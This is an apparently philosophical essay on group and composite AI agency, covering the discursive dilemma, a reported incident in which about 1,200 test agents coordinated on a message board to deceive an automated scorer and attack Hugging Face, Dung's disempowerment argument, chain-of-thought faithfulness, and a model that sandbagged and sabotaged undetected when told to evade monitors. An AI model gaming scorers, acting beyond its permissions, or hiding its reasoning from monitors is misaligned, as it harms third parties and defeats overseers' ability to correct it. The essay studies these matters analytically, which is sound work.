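| | Did the contract ban it? | Did she do it? | Must she pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
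| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge applies the law correctly, yet majorities hold that the contract banned the singer from singing elsewhere, that she did so anyway, and that she owes nothing. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that takes a view on both its decisions and its reasons for them.

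Three AI agents can end up in the same position. Suppose the library has them review every change to its programs and approve only those that fix the fault and break nothing else. Agent A reads the code, agent B runs tests and agent C searches old fault reports. When someone proposes a new line 14, A thinks it fixes the fault and breaks nothing. B thinks it fixes the fault but will break the printed receipts. C thinks it is harmless but doesn't fix the fault. If a script takes a majority vote on each of these questions and on whether to approve the change, it will record that the change fixes the fault, that it breaks nothing, and that the library should reject it. An agent that later relied on this record could draw opposite conclusions from different parts of it.

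The dilemma arises only when members disagree. Three copies of one model with the same information would usually agree, and if all the members hold the same consistent views, the majority's views are consistent too.

### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of two or more that has to judge two propositions, the combined proposition that both are true, and the negations of all three. It sets four conditions for an aggregation procedure:

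- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of views the members might have, as long as each member is consistent and has a view on everything.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are also consistent, and it has a view on everything.
- Anonymity: all members count equally, so it makes no difference who holds which views.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

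No procedure meets all four, as the three reviewers show. Two of them accept that the change fixes the fault, two that it breaks nothing, and two that it fails the library's standard. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group has to treat these three statements alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. It also contradicts itself if it rejects all three, because it then holds that the change doesn't fix the fault, breaks something, and meets the standard.

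A group that wants to be rational whatever its members think therefore has to give up one of the other conditions.

| Procedure | Fixes the fault? | Breaks nothing? | Approve? | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on everything | Yes | Yes | No | Collective rationality, because the views conflict |
| Majority vote on the decision only | No view | No view | No | Collective rationality, because the group has no view on the reasons |
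| Agent B decides everything | Yes | No | No | Anonymity |
| Majority vote on the reasons, from which the decision follows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Systematicity |

The last row is a premise-based procedure. It makes the group consistent and keeps the members equal, but the library now installs a change that two of its three reviewers would have rejected.

### Attitudes that the members don't share

List points out that, in extreme cases, a group can even hold an attitude that none of its members share. Suppose the library adds a third requirement, that every change be clearly documented. A doubts only the documentation, B doubts only that the change is harmless, and C doubts only that it fixes the fault. Each reviewer would reject the change, but each requirement has two votes out of three, so the premise-based procedure approves it.

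The group's attitudes still supervene on those of its members, because the reviewers' judgments on all the questions, together with the procedure, determine the result. But this supervenience is holistic, meaning that one may need to know the members' views on several questions to work out the group's view on one. Return to the two original requirements, and suppose C changes its mind on both, so that it now agrees with B that the change fixes the fault but breaks something else. A still votes to approve the change, and B and C still vote to reject it, but the group's decision switches from approval to rejection because only A now thinks the change breaks nothing.

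This counts against the claim that a group's beliefs are just a summary of its members' beliefs. Someone who asked all the reviewers whether to approve the change would wrongly predict what the group would do. A collection of AI agents is like a court in this respect, because its members constitute it.

A sceptic can still say that the counting rule and the votes on the reasons explain everything, so there is no need for a further believer. That seems right if the script discards the votes after counting them. It is less convincing if the group keeps its rulings and has to respect them later, as a court does with precedents. The library's reviewers might then have to plan next month's work on the assumption that line 14 is sound, although most of them doubted it. Their joint verdict would guide the group's planning as a belief would, and none of their individual opinions played that role.

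### When a country behaves like one agent

The theorem doesn't show whether a particular group behaves like a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues tested this on five simulated countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, by checking whether a simpler model with one agent per country predicted what each country did.

Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility depends on her own country's pollution, q, and on the world total, Q:

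U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

She benefits from pollution at home up to a point, but suffers from total pollution. The numbers a, b and d vary between citizens. The researchers then lowered a by different amounts for different people, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how the countries would vote if everyone took everyone else's behaviour into account.

The simpler model has only five players, and each country's utility has the same form as a citizen's. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how a change in the citizens' preferences alters their country's preferences, then tested it on 500 new examples. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts that pollution will stay at its level before the change. The table shows errors averaged over the tests and summed across the five countries.

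| How each country decides | Error when countries are modelled as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chooses the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| It takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A citizen picked at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first procedure includes payments that give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully. Its good result was guaranteed, because the sum of utilities of this form has the same form. The result for the median vote is more informative, because nobody knew beforehand that a country voting this way would act as though it had preferences of its own.

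The random procedure shows that a group can have a consistent agent in charge each time without being much of an agent itself. Whoever decides has perfectly consistent preferences, so the country never contradicts itself on any one occasion, but a new draw can bring in someone with different aims. Much of the error must come from the draw, which no one could predict from a tax.

The citizens in this simulation are equations, and Jørgensen and colleagues offer it as a proof of concept. They suggest using the method on language models, for example to check whether two models meant to argue against each other are really working together, but they haven't tried this yet.

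### Ten models guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested ten agents, all running on GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and aren't told how many of them there are. The only feedback after each round is whether the total was too high or too low.

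The game is hard for agents that think alike. If the target is 250 and all ten agents say 20, the total of 200 is too low. If they all then say 30, the total of 300 is too high, and the group may swing back and forth indefinitely. The group succeeds if five agents move to 30 and five stay at 20, but nobody can tell them which five should move.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. One gave only the rules. Another also gave every agent a persona, with a name, a job and a personality. The last added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. To look for coordination, one of his measures compares how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next with how well the individual guesses do:

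S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error, and Xₖ is how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means that the group's error carries more information about what comes next than you get by adding up the information from each agent separately. Similarly, when two switches control one lamp, you need to know the positions of both to tell whether the lamp is on.

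After correction for bias, the scores were above zero with all three prompts. However, all ten agents react to the same feedback, so one error might predict the next even if no agent took account of the others. Riedl tried to rule this out with shuffled data and baselines without coordination. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups had a result below p = 0.05, fewer than the 5 per cent normally expected by chance. The combined test was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶), so the evidence applies to the groups taken together and seldom shows that a particular group was coordinating.

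The prompts differ more clearly on another measure, which is how much information the guesses of three agents jointly provide about the group's next error. With the plain rules or with personas alone, the value was close to zero. With the added instruction to think about the other agents, it was clearly positive (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), and more of the groups contained agents with distinct, lasting habits, such as guessing high. But groups with this prompt didn't succeed significantly more often than the rest. Success was more likely when agents both overlapped in what they contributed and complemented one another, but neither feature alone predicted success.

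Three other models gave broadly similar results, but the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Qwen3 sometimes got stuck reasoning about what the other agents would do.

These groups coordinate, but they have little else that a group agent needs. The experimenter gave every agent the same goal, and the agents share only a history of "too high" and "too low" feedback. They cannot settle a disagreement or even find out that they have one. Riedl warns against reading sophisticated cognition into the result, because very simple systems can produce the same kind of statistical pattern. To test the three conditions, we need agents that can talk to one another.

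### A message board with 1,200 members

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of computer security exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents found they could leave each other messages, and on 8 July one of them started what became the main message board.

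METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

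The board was a shared store of information. The agent that started it passed a file of its findings to a newcomer with the same exercise and a far larger computing budget, and the newcomer skipped a check because the file listed it as already done. Agents also corrected one another. When some blamed memory errors for their machines' repeated restarts, others posted counterexamples and the theory lost support. Some agents arranged for information about the automated scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running, when only other agents could use it.

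The most influential belief on the board was that the scorer would read the record of the agents' actions and disqualify anyone who had obtained the code in the wrong way. This was false, because OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. According to METR, agents worked out codes within hours that could have earned them full marks, but hundreds of them then spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. The belief therefore guided the agents' actions, as beliefs do, and it spread to newcomers through the board. But many agents had also formed it by reading the same research paper, so it wasn't an attitude that the group held and its members lacked.

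### Did the agents have a common goal?

Each agent had its own exercise to pass. Those with impossible exercises all wanted a general way to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The systems attributed an interest in the scorer to 97 agents, an interest in solutions or other agents' records to 89, and a wish to help other agents to only 21. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

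People who each want to get rich don't share a goal just because they dig for gold in the same valley. Some agents gave up their own chances to help the others, which is better evidence of a common goal. Coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results. One agent first promised to do this, reasoning that "We should obey collective", but then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told it that its own result was already worthless and that the information from the experiment would save hundreds. The first agent seems to have given in, although METR couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

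The sacrifice was often small, because many of these agents believed they were bound to fail anyway. An agent with more to lose planned a risky experiment but called it off minutes before submitting, because it decided that the danger to its own result outweighed the likely benefit. But companies also depend on people who sometimes put their own interests first. METR saw hardly any agents trying to free-ride on others' work, and most shared what they found even when it didn't help them. One OpenAI researcher suggested that they did so because they had learned in training to collaborate with other agents.

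### Did they have a way of deciding?

One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Agents that received its assignments often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received a task that traced back to it. The agents also developed rules for things they shared. A file could have an owner, "HOLD" meant that others should leave something alone, and "VETO" blocked a proposal.

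Sometimes these rules worked much as they would in a well-run office. In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy, but the rules allowed only one agent to write to that location. The teammate looked up what another member had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, waited for a veto and then replaced the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate. Another time, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and first asked the board to consent or veto, but the agents dropped the idea for ethical reasons.

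At other times the rules were close to useless. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a "HOLD". Names were easy to fake or confuse. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began publishing keys to sign their messages. At least one agent then acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

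A veto rule is an aggregation procedure, because it turns the members' objections, or their silence, into a decision. But it settles one proposal at a time, so nothing in the rule prevents a new decision from contradicting an earlier one. The premise-based procedure instead derives a decision from judgments the group has already made.

### Or were they only acting alike?

On 11 July, after an agent found a way into Hugging Face and another confirmed it, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. Each agent might have reached the same conclusion separately, even though together they looked like a group changing its plan. Most were instances of the same model, had similar problems and read the same messages. Similarly, shoppers who all read a notice about a sale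 may head for the same shop without deciding anything together.

The division of labour is harder to explain this way. Similar agents that simply reacted to the same news would tend to do the same thing, whereas these took on different parts of the attack, often because a coordinator had told them to. To explain why one agent ruined its own exercise while another waited for the result, one has to mention the project they were both working on. (The AI systems that helped METR analyse the transcripts may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were, as its investigators acknowledge.)

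The organisation also depended heavily on particular members. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because something outside had shut them down. By then, all eleven agents identified in the analysis as the most important coordinators of the attack had gone, and activity fell sharply. A company might not survive such a loss either. Some of the board's practices survived, since a later set of agents found the board after 13 July and adopted its signing scheme.

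The board as a whole seems more like a field of research than a company. Physicists share results, build on one another's work and sometimes follow the lead of a famous laboratory, but physics has no procedure for forming a single view about which experiment to do next, though a single laboratory may well have one. Similarly, the team that replaced its missing file has a better claim to be a group agent than the 1,200 agents together, because it had a shared record, a joint task and rules that its members followed even when ignoring them would have been quicker.

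## What follows for AI risk and responsibility if the whole system is the agent?

Many arguments about the dangers of AI need a system that tries to do something harmful, so it matters which system does the trying. Dung, whose five dimensions allow agency to come in degrees, has also argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument has five premises:

1. By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
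2. If so, someone will build such AI by 2100.
3. If someone builds such AI by 2100, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If misaligned AI with this capability exists by 2100, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such AI tries, it will succeed by 2100.

Dung uses "disempowerment" to mean that humanity can no longer determine its own future. Everyone might be dead, or people might depend on AI as chimpanzees now depend on people. Being capable of disempowering humanity means that an AI would succeed if it tried, so the fifth premise is almost true by definition. It would be false if the attempt began before 2100 and succeeded afterwards. An AI is aligned if it tries to do what its designers want, and misaligned otherwise.

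Dung supports the first premise mainly by noting that language models have kept improving as developers made them larger. The second rests on commercial and military incentives, and on the likelihood that many companies and states will eventually be able to build such systems. The third rests on how hard it is to specify everything people care about and to make a system pursue it in situations unlike those in its training. With AI this powerful, developers might not get a second attempt. The conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises being true together. If each of the first four has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, and the fifth is certain, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

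Agency matters most in the fourth premise, because only an agent can try to do something. A landslide can destroy a village without trying to. On Dung's definition, a system that doesn't try to do anything is misaligned, because it doesn't try to do what its designers want. Such a system could make the third premise true without making the fourth more likely.

Dung defends the fourth premise with instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. According to Dung, a powerful system will try to disempower humanity if it believes that it can and that doing so would serve its goal, and if it expects the downsides to be fairly small. He adds that readers who dislike the word "believes" can substitute "represents", so the argument needs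 beliefs only in the functionalist's sense.

### Which system has to do the trying?

One objection is that language models don't try to do anything, so the fourth premise is false of them. Dung replies that current systems differ from full agents only in degree, and that developers have incentives to build agents anyway. The theory of composite agency answers the objection more directly. The library system tried to make twelve tests pass, although its model couldn't have saved a single correction. If "AI" in the fourth premise means a composite system, the objection doesn't show that the premise is false, even if it is right about the model.

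But the defender of the argument must then also show that the composite system, and not only the model, could hold the misaligned goal long enough to pursue it. Disempowering humanity would presumably take thousands of calls to the model, with the context cleared many times in between, and a model might produce a hostile plan in one reply and have no trace of it in the next. Meeting the three conditions doesn't show that a system is capable of such a plan, since the robot that sets bottles upright meets them too.

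A misaligned goal could persist in the instruction, the notes or the weights. A person could put it in the instruction, and Dung expects that some people would deliberately release a system with such a goal if they could. It could also be in the notes, as the plan for a leap-year rule was. If it were in the weights, it might return on every call without anyone writing it down.

The simulated investment fund suggests that systems differ in which of these goals they would keep. GPT-5.1, which followed its instruction over the record, would probably drop a bad goal that had got into its notes. Qwen3-235B, which generally followed the record, might keep such a goal after someone had corrected the instruction. The gap between models' rankings of outcomes and their behaviour is weak evidence against a lasting hidden goal in the weights of the models that researchers tested, and we can infer little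 from it about more capable models.

Dung considers the further objection that people have many competing motives, and that some of these, such as a dislike of being the centre of attention, restrain them from seeking power. An AI's motives might be just as mixed. He replies that current training methods seem to produce less mixed motives, because a reward function fixes the model's final goal and the model learns everything else as a means to it. This reply applies better to a model in training than to a composite system. The library system pursues a goal that someone typed in after training, and its notes and its model's general tendencies may conflict with that goal. Dung also says that an AI with mixed motives would be hard to predict and might still seek power. That is true, but it makes the fourth premise a guess about particular systems instead of a consequence of having almost any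 goal.

### Goals that anyone can read

The same architecture makes some philosophers more optimistic. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that systems like the Smallville characters are easier to align than programs that learn their goals from rewards. They need to assume only that such systems behave as though they had beliefs and desires.

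Their examples show how rewards can go wrong. Researchers wanted a program to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, and rewarded it for how high the underside of the red brick was. The program learned to turn the red brick upside down instead of stacking it. Another program learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When the researchers moved it to a place with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. People can instead tell a language agent, in English, to put the red bricks on the blue ones, or that keys are only for opening chests. The agent also stores its goals and plans as sentences, so an overseer can read them and stop it if it plans to seize power.

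To estimate the effect on risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from figures by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. These are conditional on the arrival of AGI, by which they mean AI that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Each probability in the table is also conditional on the claims above it being true.

| Claim | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
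|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than AGI that isn't | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This goes far enough to disempower humanity permanently | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | About 10% | About 0.05% | About 1.9% |

The large reductions make catastrophe about 200 times less likely, and the modest ones make it about five times less likely. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a tenfold reduction is roughly right, though they find precise probabilities hard to assign. The estimate covers only disasters in which people lose control of an AI. Yum, a critic, objects that well-aligned systems are also more useful to malicious people. Being able to read an AI's goal does give little protection when a malicious person wrote it. Kirk-Giannini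 shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that the original claim was never about misuse.

They also consider a future model with goals of its own, which might use a plan for a Valentine's Day party to pursue those goals. They think this would be very difficult. Nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent. Its weights also don't change, so it could pursue a long plan only by leaving information in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

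The claim that nobody tells the model what its outputs do is out of date. The library system's context describes its tools, so the model can learn from it that its outputs edit files. The point about memory is stronger, since the repair continued after the context was cleared only because there was a readable note. But a system may leave information elsewhere, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did on their message board. METR could learn a great deal from those messages, but only after the attack was over. A model with a goal in its weights might not need messages at all. If it formed the same aim on every call, it might look at the state of the work and continue from there, much as two friends who lose each other at a fair may both go to the main gate because each thinks it the obvious place.

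A system's written goal can also differ from the one it pursues. For example, an overseer who had read only the investment fund's prompt would have wrongly predicted what the older models bought under pressure.

### Does written reasoning show what drives the system?

An overseer can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what leads to the answer. To test this, researchers often plant a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning, the reasoning has left out a cause.

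Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of one such result. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for the answer that a biased prompt favoured without mentioning the bias. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't strongly moved by this, because nobody would give a language agent biased prompts and because GPT-4 didn't make these mistakes when they tried similar prompts.

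Later findings weaken both replies. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who gave models six kinds of hint and found that the models disclosed using them in well under 20 per cent of cases. Rewarding models for correct answers made their reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon stopped. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

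Models also reason unfaithfully when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Arcuschin and colleagues found this in leading models by looking for contradictions. For example, a model may answer "Yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" A composite system that reads email and searches the web will also encounter plenty of biased text, whatever its developers put in the prompt.

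Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study used only hints about the user's opinion and a single set of exam questions. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* summarises a study which found that written steps influence the answer more when a problem needs more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also connects the causal role of written reasoning to difficulty, by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they affect what the model writes next. Similarly, most people can add 6 and 7 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. A plan to disempower humanity would surely require a lot of written reasoning.

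This protection may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, a longer safety document, which calls the change a "substantial decrease".

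These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show its ability to do so more than its tendency. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits the findings about difficulty. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But if those flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, a model that revealed less would also have received fewer. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the written reasoning.

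Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's estimate also assumes that developers will keep building readable systems, partly because governments, companies and consumers prefer them. Astra casts doubt on this prediction. It reportedly uses a looped design, in which the model passes its internal results through the same layers several times so it can do more work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring written reasoning valuable but "fragile".

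Files of goals and notes still make honest mistakes easier to find and long plans harder to keep secret, because later calls have to rely on them, whereas a model needn't rely on its own reasoning within one reply. But the tenfold reduction in the table's third claim depends on people detecting power-seeking in time, and the recent evidence doesn't support so large a reduction.

### Who is responsible when the system does harm?

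Suppose the library also has its system collect unpaid fines. The system misreads an old note, concludes that a borrower owes £900, and passes her name to a debt collector. The developer had tested the model, the scaffold's author had followed normal practice, and the library's programmer had given a sensible instruction. People would blame a clerk who did the same thing.

List calls this kind of shortfall a responsibility gap, adapting a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap occurs when an agent that nobody regards as responsible does something for which a normal human being would have been fully responsible, but for which no one else is. The definition therefore applies to the fines system only if the system is an agent. Otherwise, the borrower's trouble is more like damage from a burst pipe, which may be nobody's fault and raises no question about who acted.

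List thinks people can be responsible for what an AI system does only if they had one of three roles:

| Role | List's examples | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | An operator who acts knowingly, willingly and without coercion | The programmer who told the system to collect fines |
| Authorising | An owner, provider or regulator | The director who approved its use |
| Design | A creator, manufacturer, software designer or policy maker | The developers of the model, the scaffold and the tools |

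Several people who may never have met share the design of a composite system. The model's developer didn't see the notes, the scaffold's author didn't train the model, and the system wrote some of the notes itself. The fault may lie only in how the parts work together. The failings behind the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster were similarly spread throughout the ferry company, and the courts held nobody as responsible as seemed fitting.

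Some of these responsibility gaps may close when one looks more closely at the people involved. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that manufacturers can't be responsible for learning machines whose behaviour they can't predict. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses them, and someone who lets an unpredictable dog loose in a playground can hardly use not knowing what it would do as an excuse. Fourie notes that after the security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026, nobody attributed the systems' unauthorised actions to a particular agent, such as the company or individual developers. This could be a real gap, or people may not have assigned the blame yet.

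A gap is also no proof that the system itself can fill it. As List says, a hurricane doesn't become responsible for its damage because there is nobody else to blame. For an agent to be responsible, List and Pettit require it to meet three further conditions:

- Normative significance: it faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- Judgmental capacity: it has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge the options.
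- Relevant control: it has the control it needs to choose between them.

### Does a composite system have enough control?

Dai allows that a language model might meet the first two conditions, since it could produce either of two texts and may be able to judge which is morally better. But she objects that the model controls only its text, because writing "action A is better than action B" isn't doing A. At most, it could be responsible for single pieces of text, not for wider patterns of harm. She accepts that the robot arm that moves bowls can act, but finds it unclear whether the arm faces any moral choice or could judge one.

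A composite system can combine what these two examples have separately. The system that collects fines could judge that £900 is absurd for a late library book and then cancel the demand. Dai's objection therefore fails for anything the system can change with its tools. It still applies to anything the tools can't affect, and wherever a person has to approve each action, since the system then only makes a recommendation.

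A system that has a tool doesn't necessarily use it according to its own judgments. Some of the models that took over the investment fund recognised the goal but kept shares that didn't fit it, even though they could have sold them. In July, by contrast, agents considered emailing the owner of a private dataset but dropped the idea for ethical reasons, so at least in that case a moral judgment seems to have changed what they did. One could test whether a system's moral judgments control its actions by changing the morally relevant facts and checking whether its actions change along with its judgments.

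Memory helps with Dai's point about patterns. A bare model can't detect that it has written forty harsh letters to the same street, but a system with a log can detect this and stop. It can't do the same for the thousands of other systems that use the same model. If all of them treat poor borrowers more harshly, the model's developer is in a better position to notice.

Dai also asks how anyone could penalise a model. Holding an agent responsible implies doing something to shape its future behaviour, and just improving the model seems a trivial way to do that. Courts can fine a company because it owns money and wants to keep it. The fines system owns nothing, and losing money might not frustrate any of its goals. The library could take away its access to debt collectors, but that is more like taking a faulty lift out of service than punishing someone.

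A reprimand might work better. Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if others can challenge its actions with moral reasons and it can respond with reasons of its own. List thinks well-organised companies are conversable and future AI systems could be. If the borrower complained that the demand was unfair, the system, unlike a lift, could reconsider, withdraw the demand, and write a note that changed how it treated the next borrower.

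But conversability also requires that a system give the reasons it acted on, so the findings about unfaithful reasoning matter here too. If a system acts on a hint and then cites something else, the borrower gets an explanation that doesn't describe what happened. List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would record a machine's sensor readings and internal states, like a flight recorder. A composite system's logs already do part of this by recording which note the scaffold retrieved and which tool it ran, even when the model's stated reasons are unreliable.

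List accepts that existing systems may not be fit to be held responsible. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative who takes over full responsibility for it, meets the conditions for being held responsible. Assets or insurance would cover compensation. Where it is unrealistic to make the system a responsible agent, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was at fault. The food industry already works this way.

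A reviewer of List's paper suggested another possibility, similar to an employer's liability for its staff. Whoever deployed a system would be liable if it behaved unreasonably, by an objective standard, while serving their purposes, even if the system couldn't understand moral reasons. Fourie similarly separates legal from moral agency, and holds that legal agency for AI could add to the responsibility of developers and owners but never replace it. Under either rule, the library would have to compensate the borrower, and couldn't avoid doing so by arguing that the system had acted on its own.
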